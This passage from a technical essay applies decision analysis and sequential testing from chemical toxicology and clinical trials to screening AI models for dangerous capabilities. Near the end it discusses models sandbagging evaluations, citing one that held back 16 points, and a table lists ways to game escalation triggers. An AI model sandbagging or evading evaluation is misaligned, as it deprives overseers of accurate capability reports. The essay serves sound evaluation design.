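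The average number of studies per detection understates how many more studies each extra detection takes as the developer lowers the cut-off. Under the low cut-off, the developer runs only 18 studies for each dangerous version it catches, but it would have caught most of those versions with the high cut-off too. Going from the low cut-off to studying all 200 versions would take about 760 more studies per extra detection. At that point the developer would do better to improve the deep study, which under the low cut-off already misses more dangerous versions (0.38) than the screen does (0.20).

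The two cut-offs send 11% and 31% of versions to a deep study. For comparison, the National Research Council reported in 2006 that the EPA gave about 20% of new industrial chemicals a detailed review. The EPA's screen was typically a computer prediction based on the chemical's structure, because only about 15% of manufacturers' notices contained any health or safety data.

The chance of missing all four dangerous versions under the high cut-off depends on how alike they are, which these averages don't show. If the four are unrelated, the chance is less than 1%. If they are near-copies of one model, so that the tests catch all of them or none, it is 28%.

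### Clear, study or add safeguards

Whether one more detection is worth 74 studies depends on how much a missed model costs. The National Research Council's *Toxicity Testing* (1984) defines the value of information as the amount by which it reduces the expected cost of misclassifying a chemical. A test is worth running if that value exceeds the test's price.

The same reasoning gives a rule for AI models. After the screen, the developer puts the probability that the model is dangerous at p. A deep study costs c, including the cost of any delay. Releasing a dangerous model without safeguards causes a loss of L. Putting safeguards on a safe model costs F, for example in lost sales and refusals of legitimate requests. The deep study has sensitivity a and specificity b. The developer has three options, with these expected costs:

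- **Clear the model:** pL
- **Add safeguards without a study:** (1 − p)F
- **Run the deep study and follow its result:** c + p(1 − a)L + (1 − p)(1 − b)F

The last line is the price of the study plus the cost of its two kinds of error. Suppose c = 2, L = 1,000 and F = 20, all in millions of dollars, with a = 0.90 and b = 0.95. For a model with p = 2%, the average cost is 20 for clearing, 19.6 for safeguards and about 5 for the study, so the study is the best choice.

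At a low enough p, clearing is cheapest. Setting the cost of clearing equal to the cost of studying and solving for p gives the lower cut-off:

lower cut-off = [c + (1 − b)F] / [aL + (1 − b)F] = 3/901, or about 0.3%

At a high enough p, it is cheapest to add safeguards straight away. Setting that cost equal to the cost of studying gives the upper cut-off:

upper cut-off = (bF − c) / [(1 − a)L + bF] = 17/119, or about 14%

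The developer should clear models below 0.3%, study those between 0.3% and 14%, and add safeguards without a study above 14%.

For the most suspicious models, it's better to skip the study and add safeguards directly. The study misses one dangerous model in ten, and at p = 14% those misses alone cost about 14 on average, while adding safeguards costs 17. Above that point, the study costs more than it saves. Developers sometimes act this way already, as OpenAI did when it treated models as past a threshold because it couldn't rule out that they had crossed it.

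In an example from toxicology, the National Research Council's 1984 committee cited estimates of about 130,000 cancer deaths a year from smoking and about 10 from vinyl chloride, an industrial chemical. The smoking estimate could be wrong by a factor of three and cigarette smoke would still count as a major hazard, so more testing would hardly improve its classification. The committee thought it more useful to test a chemical that resembled vinyl chloride and caused mutations in laboratory tests but had not yet been tested on rodents.

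The rule assumes that safeguards work perfectly. If they prevent only part of the loss, the formulas still hold if L is the part they prevent. Safeguards that prevent half the loss would move the cut-offs to 0.7% and 25%. A developer with safeguards that weak should also consider not releasing the model, an option the rule leaves out.

### How the cut-offs move

| Change from the starting values | Lower cut-off | Upper cut-off |
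|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33% | 14% |
| Study costs 10 (was 2) | 1.2% | 7.6% |
| Missed danger costs 10,000 (was 1,000) | 0.03% | 1.7% |
| Missed danger costs 100 | 3.3% | 59% |
| Needless safeguards cost 100 (was 20) | 0.8% | 48% |
| Needless safeguards cost 5 | 0.25% | 2.6% |
| Deep study's sensitivity is 0.99 (was 0.90) | 0.30% | 59% |

A more expensive study narrows the range from both ends. A larger loss from missed dangers lowers both cut-offs, while costlier safeguards raise both.

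A larger L justifies deep studies of models that the developer would otherwise have cleared, but it also means that many other models should skip the deep study and go straight to safeguards. When L is 10,000, even a model with p = 2% is above the upper cut-off. Raising that cut-off back to 14% would require a deep study that missed 1% of dangerous models instead of 10%.

A deep study is most valuable where clearing and adding safeguards cost the same, at p = F/(F + L), or about 2%. Either option then costs 19.6 on average, while the study's errors cost 2.9, so the study saves 16.7 before subtracting its price. In general, the most it can save is (a + b − 1) × FL/(F + L). The two cut-offs meet when the study's price reaches this amount, and above it the developer should never run the study. A study is worth nothing if a + b = 1, because it then flags safe and dangerous models equally often,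 or if the developer would do the same thing whatever the result.

To convert a model's score into a probability of danger, testers need the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times as common that score is among dangerous models as among safe ones. Multiplying it by the odds of danger before the screen gives the odds after it. In the cohort, the odds start at 4 to 196, or 1 to 49. A score 8 times as common among dangerous models raises them to 8 to 49, which makes p about 14%. To clear a model, the developer needs a score at least 6 times as common among *safe* models. If the number of dangerous versions doubled to 8 in 200, the score would have to be about 12 times as common. A fixed score cut-off therefore becomes too lenient as models improve and more of them are dangerous.

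With the high cut-off, versions that pass the screen still have a 0.45% chance of being dangerous. That is above 0.33%, the level below which a version can be cleared without a confirmatory study, so the developer ought to study them too, and the screen doesn't reduce the number of studies. With the low cut-off, the chance is 0.15%, so versions that pass can be cleared without a study.

The low cut-off also gives the lowest total cost for studies, misses and needless safeguards. The programme costs about 764 with the low cut-off, 996 if the developer studies every model, and 1,185 with the high cut-off. Because a missed model is so expensive, the high cut-off, which has a sensitivity of 0.80, is worse than no screen.

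### Lave and Omenn on tests for cancer

The classic use of this reasoning is in testing chemicals that might cause cancer. The standard test exposes rats and mice to high doses for about two years, then checks their tissues for tumours. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Doubts Raised on Testing for Carcinogens*, the test could cost $1 million per chemical in 1988. US industry was making or processing at least 50,000 chemicals, so testing them all would have cost about $50 billion.

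The alternative was a set of short-term tests, which expose cells to a chemical and look for genetic damage. Lave and Omenn (1986), in *Cost-effectiveness of short-term tests for carcinogenicity*, argued that the latest tests were accurate enough to screen the many chemicals that nobody had tested properly. Their decision analysis in *Screening Toxic Chemicals* (1988) weighs a test's price, sensitivity and specificity against the social cost of classifying carcinogens as safe and harmless chemicals as carcinogens. It shows that the best screening test may be neither the most accurate nor the cheapest.

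The same pattern holds in the AI example. For a model with p = 2%, the deep study above has an expected total cost of about 5, including the cost of its errors. A test that costs 0.1, with sensitivity and specificity both 0.60, has an expected total cost of about 16. One that costs 8, with a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.99, has an expected total cost of 8.6.

Lave, Omenn and two colleagues then applied the method to the rodent test itself in a 1988 paper in *Nature*. *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty* (Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues, 2022) explains that Lave's group set up a two-by-two table of whether a chemical causes cancer in humans and whether it does so in rodents, and used it to compare the value of testing with that of not testing.

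Nobody knew how well rodent tests predict human cancer, so Lave's group estimated it from how well results in rats and mice predict each other. About half the chemicals that the National Toxicology Program had tested caused tumours in rats or mice, and the two species gave the same result 70% of the time. Since humans differ more from rodents than rats do from mice, the group took 70% as the upper limit on the accuracy of rodent tests for humans. It then assigned costs to the errors, counting extra cancers from missed carcinogens and the lost benefits of chemicals that people stopped using.

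The Los Angeles Times' *Rat Studies’ Value Doubted* quotes a group that called rodent tests "rarely the best approach" to classifying human carcinogens. The group concluded that the rodent test wasn't cost-effective for most chemicals and that society would do better to rely on several short-term tests.

A rough calculation with the formula above shows why the cost of such a test is hard to justify. A $1 million test with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.70 is worth running only if FL/(F + L) is more than $2.5 million. For that, a missed carcinogen and a needless restriction must each cost more than $2.5 million, and a needless restriction may well cost less for a chemical with small sales.

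An accuracy of 70% is also less impressive when compared with the rate expected by chance. Gold, Manley and Ames (1992) estimated that a chemical that is positive in one rodent species has about a 75% chance of being positive in another. But about half of the tested chemicals are positive in each species, so chance alone would give 50%.

Critics had good objections. A single accuracy figure does not distinguish false alarms from missed carcinogens, and Jerry Rice of the National Cancer Institute told the Los Angeles Times that, with very few exceptions, substances that cause tumours in humans also cause them in another species. If so, the rodent test's sensitivity is much higher than 70% and most of its errors are false alarms. For example, gasoline vapours caused kidney tumours in male rats, possibly because of a protein that only male rats have. A negative result would then be more reassuring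 than Lave's group allowed, which matters when the test is used to clear chemicals.

The short-term tests also had the serious weakness of missing the same carcinogens. Raymond Tennant of the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences studied four of them and found that all four missed the three most potent carcinogens in his sample and three weaker ones. Three harmless chemicals tested positive. If four tests each caught half of all carcinogens and their errors were independent, together they would miss only one in sixteen. But these tests all looked for damage to genetic material, so they could all miss chemicals that cause cancer indirectly.

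Gary Williams of the American Health Foundation, who favoured short-term tests, replied that it was an open question whether indirect effects at high doses matter to humans. If they don't, some of the misses may be excusable, but it is risky to assume this for the most potent carcinogens in a study. Lave's group was probably right that giving every chemical the rodent test would waste money, but Tennant's results are a strong reason not to clear chemicals on short-term tests alone.

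Yokota, Gray and colleagues (2004) later made the method more realistic. In *Tiered Chemical Testing*, they applied it to a voluntary EPA programme that began with 23 chemicals that children might be exposed to. They found that exposure levels and the cost of controls strongly affected whether more testing was worthwhile. The best strategy also depended on whether the regulator wanted to maximise net benefits, reduce exposure as far as possible while the benefits still exceeded the costs, or keep cancer risk below a fixed level.

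Omenn, Stuebbe and Lave (1995), in *Predictions of rodent carcinogenicity testing results*, calculated the sensitivity and specificity of each prediction method from a contest in which researchers predicted the outcomes of rodent tests. AI developers could make similar calculations for benchmarks by recording what each one predicts before a deep study begins.

Regulators have made little use of this work. EPA (2023) lists both *Nature* papers among its examples and notes that applications to real problems in toxicology are lacking.

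### Choosing a cut-off when p and L are unknown

An AI developer knows roughly what a deep study costs and can estimate the cost of needless safeguards. But it has no good estimate of p, because few models have had a deep study, or of L, because the worst harms have never happened. Later audits of cleared models can improve the estimate of p, but the developer has to set the first cut-off before those audits.

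The National Academies also had to guess when it described an illustrative system for testing chemicals in its 1984 report. It assumed that 95% of chemicals had low cancer potency, 4% medium and 1% high, and called these estimates "highly speculative". L is probably harder to guess than p, because reasonable people could disagree by more than a factor of 100 about the harm from a biological attack. In the table above, raising L by that factor, from 100 to 10,000, lowers the lower cut-off about a hundredfold.

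Some decisions don't require knowing p or L, because a deep study can never save more than (a + b − 1)F, which is 17 in the example. If the study costs more than that and the developer isn't confident enough to clear the model, the developer should add the safeguards. This will often be the right choice when safeguards cause legitimate users little trouble.

The choice between clearing and studying a model depends almost entirely on pL, the expected loss from releasing it without safeguards. In the example, the developer should clear a model only if pL is below about 3.3, which is less than twice the price of a deep study. People who disagree about the individual values of p and L may still agree that pL is far above this threshold.

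Hagiwara and colleagues describe a regulator who does not need to put a value on harm. The regulator sets a tolerable level of risk, then acts if there is at least a 95% chance that the true risk is higher, does nothing if there is at least a 95% chance that it is lower, and otherwise asks for more tests. An AI developer could adopt this rule, but the developer's risk estimates are so uncertain that many models would still call for more tests even after a deep study. The developer would need to decide in advance how to treat those models, and applying safeguards is the safer default.

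Another way to avoid putting a price on harm is to compare tests by their cost per correct decision, as Price, Hubbell and colleagues (2021) do in *A Framework that Considers the Impacts of Time, Cost, and Uncertainty*. They take the number of years in which regulators can use a test's results, counting later years for less, and multiply it by the chance that the resulting decision is correct. They then divide the test's cost by that product.

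In their example, a ten-year test that costs $5 million and leads to the right decision 90% of the time scores $0.85 million over 20 years. By the same method, a one-year test that costs $1 million and is right 80% of the time would score about $0.09 million. Price and colleagues found that making a test five times cheaper or faster could matter more than making its results five times less uncertain.

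This measure is a poor guide for catastrophic risks because it counts all wrong decisions equally. In the cohort of 200, a developer that cleared every version without testing would be right 98% of the time at no cost.

Many developers will probably set the cut-off by how many deep studies they can afford. They should then work out what that choice implies about L, the harm from missing a dangerous model. In the cohort, moving from the high cut-off to the low one costs about $220 million per extra detection, including the cost of needless safeguards. A developer that keeps the high cut-off is therefore acting as if L is less than $220 million. Deep studies of every model would be worthwhile only if L were more than about $2.3 billion.

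Even if a missed model had only a 1% chance of causing $200 billion of damage, which OpenAI's framework would count as severe harm, the expected loss from missing it would be $2 billion. With an expected loss that large, the low cut-off is clearly better than the high one, and studying all 200 versions is almost worth the money.

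## Deciding how many tests to run

A screen with 100 tasks and a cut-off of 50 rarely needs all 100. Testers can stop once a model has solved 50 tasks, or has failed 51 and can no longer reach the cut-off. They can stop much earlier if they accept a small, known chance of error. The costs in the previous section determine how many misses are tolerable, and the aim is to stay within that limit using as few tasks as possible.

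### Wald's sequential test

*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) describes the classic method for deciding how many tests to run, which Wald developed for quality control in factories. The tester checks the evidence after every result and stops once it is strong enough to accept or reject the hypothesis.

Suppose a harmless agent succeeds on 5% of tasks and a dangerous one on 20%. The developer will accept flagging 10% of harmless agents (α = 0.10) and missing 1% of dangerous ones (β = 0.01). After each task, the tester updates the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results so far if the agent is dangerous divided by their probability if it is harmless. A success multiplies the ratio by 0.20/0.05 = 4, and a failure by 0.80/0.95 = 0.842. The tester escalates if the ratio rises to an upper limit A, clears the agent if it falls to a lower limit B, and otherwise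 runs another task.

The two error rates determine the limits. Every sequence of results that ends in escalation is at least A times as probable for a dangerous agent as for a harmless one. Adding up all these sequences gives 1 − β for dangerous agents and α for harmless ones, so 1 − β must be at least A × α. The same argument for sequences that end in clearance shows that β is at most B × (1 − α). Wald treated both as equalities:

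A = (1 − β)/α = 0.99/0.10 = 9.9

B = β/(1 − α) = 0.01/0.90 = 0.011

If an agent succeeds at its first two tasks, the ratio rises to 16 and the tester escalates. An agent that fails every task is cleared after 27 failures, when the ratio, 0.842 to the 27th power, first falls below 0.011. Each success adds about eight to the number of failures required, so an agent with one success needs 35 failures. Each failure lowers the ratio, so an agent with many failures needs more successes to reach the upper limit. Two successes are enough only if they come within the first 4 tasks, three within the first 13, and four within the first 22.

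The average number of tasks in the test equals the average final value of the logarithm of the ratio divided by its average change per task. This gives −3.82/−0.094, or about 41 tasks, for a harmless agent and 2.22/0.140, or about 16, for a dangerous one.

These figures are slightly off because the ratio moves in jumps and usually overshoots the limit. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) identifies this overshoot as the source of error in Wald's approximation. Counting every possible path gives about 44 tasks for a harmless agent and 20 for a dangerous one. The actual false alarm rate is about 6% and the actual miss rate is about 0.9%, both within their limits.

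A simpler rule with the same miss rate is to run 21 tasks and escalate if the agent succeeds at any of them. A dangerous agent fails all 21 with probability 0.8^21, or 0.9%, but a harmless agent succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.95^21, or 66%. Wald's test runs an average of 23 more tasks on a harmless agent, which would cost about $230 at the $10 per run that UK AISI reported for its hacking puzzles. For 100 harmless agents, the simpler rule saves $23,000 on tasks but triggers about 60 extra deep studies, which would cost $120 million at the previous section's figure of $2 million per study.

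The fairest comparison for Wald's test is the smallest fixed test that meets both limits, which has 62 tasks and escalates on six or more successes. On average, Wald's test is 29% shorter for harmless agents and two-thirds shorter for dangerous ones. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no test with error rates as low is shorter on average in either case. ISO (2006) gives this shorter average length as the main reason to use sequential plans when inspecting goods.

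The guarantees cover only the two success rates that the tester chose. An agent that succeeds on 11% of tasks falls between them, and the test escalates it about 60% of the time. If 11% would already be dangerous, the tester should have set the upper rate there and accepted a longer test.

### Planned looks and two-stage trials

Wald's test is slow for agents because it runs one task at a time. If each task takes eight hours, 44 in a row take more than two weeks, whereas 62 in parallel finish overnight. Testers can keep much of the saving in tasks by running them in batches and checking the results after each batch.

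Testers who check results as data come in can't apply an ordinary significance test each time without raising the false positive rate. Suppose two models are equally good and the tester checks for a difference at the usual 5% level. One check gives a false positive 5% of the time. With five equally spaced checks, stopping at the first significant result, the rate is 14%, and with ten it is 19%. A tester who kept checking forever would be certain to find a "significant" difference eventually. Each check is another chance to get a significant result by luck, and stopping there means never collecting the data that might have reversed it.

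Group sequential designs correct for this by fixing the number of looks in advance and demanding stronger evidence at each. After look k, with N tasks completed so far, the tester calculates

Z = (difference in scores) / √(variance / N)

and stops if Z is beyond that look's limit. The designer sets the limits so that the chance of crossing any of them by luck is 5% in total. For five looks, Pocock's version uses a limit of 2.41 every time, instead of the usual 1.96. The O'Brien–Fleming version starts at 4.56 and falls to 2.04, so it rarely stops early but loses almost nothing at the end. A screen could combine them, with a Pocock-style limit for escalating and an O'Brien–Fleming-style limit for clearing, since clearing too early is the worse mistake. The formula assumes a roughly normal distribution, so when successes are rare the designer should calculate the limits from exact binomial probabilities.

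Simon's two-stage design, which is common in early cancer trials, has a single interim look. Law, Grayling and Mander (2019), in *Optimal curtailed designs for single arm phase II clinical trials*, describe a trial that would stop after 19 patients if four or fewer responded. Otherwise it would continue to 54 patients, and the drug would go forward if more than 15 responded. If q is the chance of stopping at the interim look, the expected size is

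first stage + (1 − q) × second stage

This design works well for AI too, with a harmless model in place of a useless drug. For the 5% and 20% agents, a tester could run 34 tasks and clear any agent with no more than one success. The tester would give the others 31 more tasks and escalate those with at least six successes in total. A harmless agent has a 49% chance of being cleared at the first stage, so the expected number of tasks for such an agent is 34 + 0.51 × 31, or about 50.

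| Rule | False alarms | Misses | Average tasks, harmless agent | Average tasks, dangerous agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 tasks, escalate on any success | 66% | 0.9% | 21 | 21 |
| 62 tasks, escalate on six successes | 9% | 0.9% | 62 | 62 |
| Two stages, 34 then 31 tasks | 10% | 0.9% | 50 | 65 |
| Wald's test | 6% | 0.9% | 44 | 20 |

Simon's design never escalates early, so it doesn't shorten the testing of dangerous agents. Law and colleagues remove this restriction with *curtailment*, which means stopping as soon as the final decision is certain or very likely. When they optimised for average trial size, their designs were 22% to 55% smaller than Simon's. Stopping only when the decision is certain doesn't change the error rates. In the 62-task test, the sixth success makes escalation certain, and a dangerous agent reaches it after about 30 tasks on average.

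Early stopping distorts the score. If Wald's test escalates an agent after two successes, the agent's recorded success rate is 100%, though its true rate may be 20%. Law and colleagues discuss corrected estimates for trials. A developer that wants to compare models' scores could also run a small fixed set of tasks on each model.

### Multistage screening and pooled tests

Drug companies start with thousands of compounds and put the survivors of each stage through a more expensive test. The expected cost per compound is

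c₁ + P₁c₂ + P₂c₃ + …

where each c is the price of a stage and each P is the share of compounds that get through all the stages before it. Suppose 10 of 10,000 compounds work. The three stages cost $1, $50 and $2,000 per compound, and each of the first two keeps 95% of the working compounds and 10% of the others. About 1,009 compounds reach the second stage and 109 reach the third. The total cost is about $278,000, compared with $20 million for running the third test on everything.

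The cost formula applies equally to AI, but AI developers can tolerate fewer misses than drug companies. The first two stages discard one of the ten working compounds on average, which hardly matters to a company that needs only one good drug. An AI developer needs to find every dangerous model. Keeping total misses to 1% over three stages with independent errors would require a sensitivity of about 99.7% at each stage.

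Pooling saves tests in a different way. Robert Dorfman proposed it in 1943 for finding syphilis among US army recruits. A laboratory mixes blood from k recruits and tests the mixture. A negative result clears all k, and after a positive one the laboratory tests each recruit separately. If a share p of recruits are infected, the expected number of tests per recruit is

1/k + 1 − (1 − p)^k

If 2% of recruits are infected, the best group size is 8, which requires an average of 0.27 tests per recruit, or about 55 tests for 200 people. If more than about 31% are infected, pooling no longer reduces the number of tests.

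The nearest equivalent to testing a pooled sample of AI models is to test the most capable version in a family and, if it is safe, clear the rest. If it is flagged, each remaining version needs its own test. When the chance of flagging the most capable version is π, a family of k versions needs 1 + π(k − 1) tests on average. For eight versions and π = 15%, the average is about two tests instead of eight.

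The analogy is loose because a pooled sample contains blood from every recruit, while the strongest version only stands in for the others. A smaller version with extra training in biology could be more dangerous than the flagship, and so could one that refuses less. Testing a single version is therefore reasonable only if it is at least as capable as the others on every endpoint and testers have dealt with its refusals. When in doubt, a developer should test two or three versions that differ in the relevant ways.

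### Tests that stay valid at any moment

Group sequential designs require the tester to plan the interim looks at the data, but evaluations often end for unplanned reasons. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), on testing models that read financial charts, mentions budget limits and providers that withdraw a model. *Always-valid* methods keep their guarantee no matter when or why the tester stops.

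The usual building block is an *e-value*, a non-negative number that averages at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. It works like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the game is fair or unfavourable, so the chance of ever having $20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the game lasts. The tester can therefore reject the hypothesis whenever the e-value reaches 1/α, with at most an α chance of ever rejecting it wrongly.

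Wald's likelihood ratio is one such bet. For a harmless agent, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 0.842 = 1, so the bet is fair, and escalating when the money reaches 1/0.10 = 10 keeps false alarms below 10%. To clear an agent, the tester uses the inverse ratio to bet against the hypothesis that it is dangerous. Each failure multiplies the money by 1.19, so 27 straight failures take it past the clearing threshold of 1/0.01 = 100. The rule is almost identical to Wald's, but its guarantee is exact and holds even if the success rate varies between tasks. It requires only that, given the results so far, a harmless agent's chance of success never exceeds 5% and a dangerous agent's never falls below 20%.

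A *confidence sequence* gives a range for a model's score that stays valid however many tests have been run. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, construct one by running a separate bet against each possible score and keeping the scores whose bets have not yet reached 1/α. A 95% confidence sequence has at least a 95% chance of covering the true score at all sample sizes at once, whereas an ordinary 95% confidence interval offers 95% coverage only at one planned sample size. The sequence is therefore wider, so a tester who is certain to check the results only once should use the ordinary interval.

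Developers with an established fixed-size test can also convert it into one that can stop early. Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, calculate after each result the probability that the planned test will reject the hypothesis, assuming the hypothesis is true for all remaining data. Testing can stop once that probability is high enough.

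In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) use betting to decide when a developer has seen enough kinds of failure. Their method puts an upper limit on the chance that the next session will show a kind of failure testers haven't seen. They tried it on records of about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, whose failures they sorted into 538 kinds. Bringing the limit below 10% took 3,045 sessions on average. That is a lot of testing for a weak assurance, since at most about 21% of the sessions contained any failure, new or not.

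Li and colleagues also tested a procedure that relies on a cheap, imperfect automatic labeller and checks only a sample of sessions against reference labels, which are treated as correct. It needed only 896 reference labels but 8,943 sessions. Compared with using reference labels throughout, this saves 2,149 labels and adds 5,898 sessions, so it is worthwhile if a reference label costs more than about 2.7 times as much as running a session. An AI judge supplied the reference labels in the experiment, but the saving would matter more if people had to. The method assumes that test sessions resemble real use or differ from it in a known way, so it is of little help in assessing the risk from attackers, who deliberately look for unusual inputs.

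### Savings in tests of language models

*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applied a group sequential design to the recorded answers of 206 models that handle images and text. Stopping once the score was known to within 2.5 points used only 20% of the examples. A separate exercise with a stricter target of 2 points used 50%, or 30% when any model that scored below 60 points was also dropped. Dropping low-scoring models is close to what a screen does, because a model far from the cut-off needs only a rough score.

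The savings shrink as models become harder to tell apart. Comparisons usually saved at least 60% of the examples when the models were more than 2 points apart, but typically needed the whole benchmark when the gap was less than 1.2 points. The sequential method distinguished 76% of 1,000 pairs of models, compared with 55% for a fixed sample of 1,200 examples. This is partly because the sequential method could use up to about 14,400 examples on a difficult pair.

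*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) used Wald's test to check whether a change had made an agent worse. A fixed test that can detect a 10-point drop needs about 100 runs per scenario, and Wald's test cut the number of runs by 78%. *AgentAssay* also allows a verdict of "inconclusive". A screen should allow this too, because a model has not been cleared if the budget runs out before the evidence reaches either limit.

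The same idea can shorten individual runs. In *E-valuator* (2025), a second model scores each step of an agent's work, and a sequential test on those scores lets testers stop a run that is probably failing while limiting how often they stop a good one. Wald's error guarantee doesn't hold in every setting, however. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) used Wald's test to decide when a model had generated enough answers to the same question. The test worked well in practice but lacked the guarantee, so the paper also introduced a betting version with a valid one.

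Testers can also save by choosing better questions. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, borrow *item response theory* from educational testing. It gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which is how sharply the question separates strong from weak models:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

information = a² × P × (1 − P)

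The method estimates a and b from earlier models' answers. It then repeatedly gives the new model the most informative question left and updates its estimate of θ. A question is most informative when the model has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. If a = 2, a question two units harder than that gives one-fourteenth as much information. On MMLU, a large general-knowledge benchmark, the method gave less noisy scores than random selection with one-fiftieth as many questions, and its scores better predicted results on a related benchmark.

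A screen that uses this method should use questions whose difficulty is close to the cut-off, because the tester only needs to know whether a model is below it. Questions matched to a weak model's ability would measure that ability more precisely than the tester needs.

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, tested adaptive selection on six safety benchmarks. They measured how many questions it took to rank ten new models with a 0.90 correlation to the full benchmark's ranking. Adaptive selection needed 6 of 5,694 questions on AIR-Bench 2024 and 78 of 1,273 on the biology part of WMDP, which tests knowledge relevant to weapons. Random selection did equally well on HarmBench and better on SafetyBench, where it reached 0.90 with about 556 questions while adaptive selection was still at 0.82 after 3,000.

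Such a ranking isn't accurate enough to clear models. The correlation would still be 0.93 if the most dangerous of the ten models came fourth and the rest stayed in order. The method also estimates question difficulty from older models, and a new model may have different strengths. If every model gets the same few highly informative questions, leaking them into training data would do far more damage than leaking a few questions from a large random set.

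Random selection is a respectable alternative. Hsu and Shekhar found that it sometimes beat their adaptive methods, and *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) reports that it often performs well but varies from one draw to the next. For k questions out of N, the standard error of a model's score is

√(variance/k × (N − k)/(N − 1))

If a model can answer half the questions in WMDP's biology section without guessing, its score on 78 random questions would have a standard error of 5.5 points. That is precise enough if the model is 25 points below the cut-off, but not if it is 5 points below.

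### Related tasks and unequal difficulty

All these savings depend on each result adding new evidence. BSI's *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes*, a standard for factory inspection, assumes that faults are independent and warns that one fault may share a cause with others. Results on AI tasks often share causes too. For example, a benchmark may contain many versions of one puzzle, and a model that has learned the trick will solve them all.

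Suppose the tester in the Wald example runs tasks in groups of nine, and an agent always solves either all nine or none. Then 27 straight failures provide only as much evidence as three independent failures. A dangerous agent fails three groups in a row with probability 0.8³, so the test misses 51% of dangerous agents instead of 1%. It also flags 14% of harmless agents, because solving one group is enough to trigger escalation.

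When tasks in a group are less closely related, survey statisticians divide the number of tasks by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the group size and ρ is the correlation within groups. With groups of nine and a correlation of 0.3, 27 tasks provide about as much information as eight independent ones. Always-valid methods don't correct for this correlation by themselves. The safest remedy is to treat each group as one result, as BSI advises for several faults in the same item. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* places one bet per block of related questions. Running the same task nine times creates the same problem, because the runs show how reliably the agent does that task but little about other tasks.

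The order of tasks matters when they differ in difficulty. Suppose a dangerous agent can solve exactly the 20 easiest of 100 tasks. If the tester starts with the hardest, the agent fails the first 27 and the tester clears it every time. If the tester starts with the easiest, a harmless agent that can solve only five tasks solves the first two and the tester escalates it. Drawing tasks at random fixes both problems, but the result then applies only to the agent's average success rate on that set of tasks.

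That average can hide a dangerous strength. An agent that solves every task of one kind and none of the other 19 kinds has an average success rate of 5%, the same as the harmless agent. To rule this out, the tester needs a separate guarantee for each kind of task. Hait (2026) calculates in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* that, in a simple symmetrical case, separate guarantees for J groups require at least about J times as many tests as one guarantee for the average. For 20 kinds of task, a screen that cost $500 per model would then cost at least about $10,000. That is still far less than a deep study costs, so separate guarantees are worth paying for on the few kinds of task that could be catastrophic on their own.

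## When a result triggers a deep study, and what happens meanwhile

A score at or above the cut-off is the most obvious reason to order a deep study. Developers also use at least five others: a jump over the previous model, elapsed time, a new modality or tool, an unexpectedly low score, and an expert's concern. Each catches some models that the others miss, so a careful programme orders a deep study when any one of them applies. It also needs a plan for how to handle the model in the weeks before the study is finished.

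### Six reasons to escalate

A cut-off catches models that do well on the tested ability, but it misses untested abilities and treats all scores below it alike. The Frontier Model Forum suggests also considering how far a model is below a capability threshold. If even a large measurement error wouldn't bring the model close to the threshold, a modest gain needs no deep study. Near the threshold, a small gain on a benchmark may be real progress towards a dangerous capability.

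Some developers also decide in advance how large an improvement will trigger a fuller assessment, even if the model still seems far from the threshold. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that scores on hacking puzzles rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. A cut-off of 80% would have flagged neither model, but a gain of 49 points in three months is a strong warning about the next model. A trigger based on improvement stops working near the top of a benchmark, because a model whose predecessor scored 95% can gain at most 5 points.

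A trigger based on elapsed time catches improvements made after a test, such as better tools and prompts, and requires no measurement. But it misses anything that happens between test dates. Those 49 points took three months, half the six-month interval that Anthropic used to allow.

New modalities and tools can make a model more dangerous without raising its scores. The Frontier Model Forum gives computer use and extended reasoning as examples of new abilities that may need their own assessment, even if the model looks weaker on traditional benchmarks. A model that can follow live video of a laboratory bench might help a novice more than a model with better exam results would. Many new features don't add risk, though, because attackers can already get the same help from existing methods. A trigger based on new features also misses tools that users attach after release.

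An unexpectedly low score may come from a faulty set-up or from sandbagging. Testers need a forecast to tell when a score is unexpectedly low. Suppose they can predict a model's score from its other results, with a standard deviation of 5 points in the error, and they investigate any score more than 10 points below the forecast. They will investigate about 2% of models that are not sandbagging. They will flag 88% of models that hold back 16 points, as Astra did when OpenAI told it to sandbag, but only 16% of models that hold back 5.

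Finally, an expert may notice something that nobody built a test for, such as one alarming transcript among ordinary scores. But experts can only notice problems in the material they look at, and colleagues stop listening to those who raise many false alarms.

Developers under pressure to release can game all six triggers:

| Trigger | How a developer could game it | What makes this harder |
|---|---|---|
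| Score above the cut-off | Use a weak set-up, or raise the cut-off after seeing the score | Fix both before the run |
| Jump over the previous model | Release many small improvements | Compare with the last model that had a deep study |
| Elapsed time | Run a superficial study to restart the clock | Define the least that counts as a study |
| New modality or tool | Call the change a minor product update | Publish a list of changes that always count |
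| Unexpectedly low score | Forecast a low score | Have someone outside the launch team make the forecast |
| Expert concern | Consult only agreeable experts | Let named outside experts order a study |

### Fixed rules and case-by-case judgement

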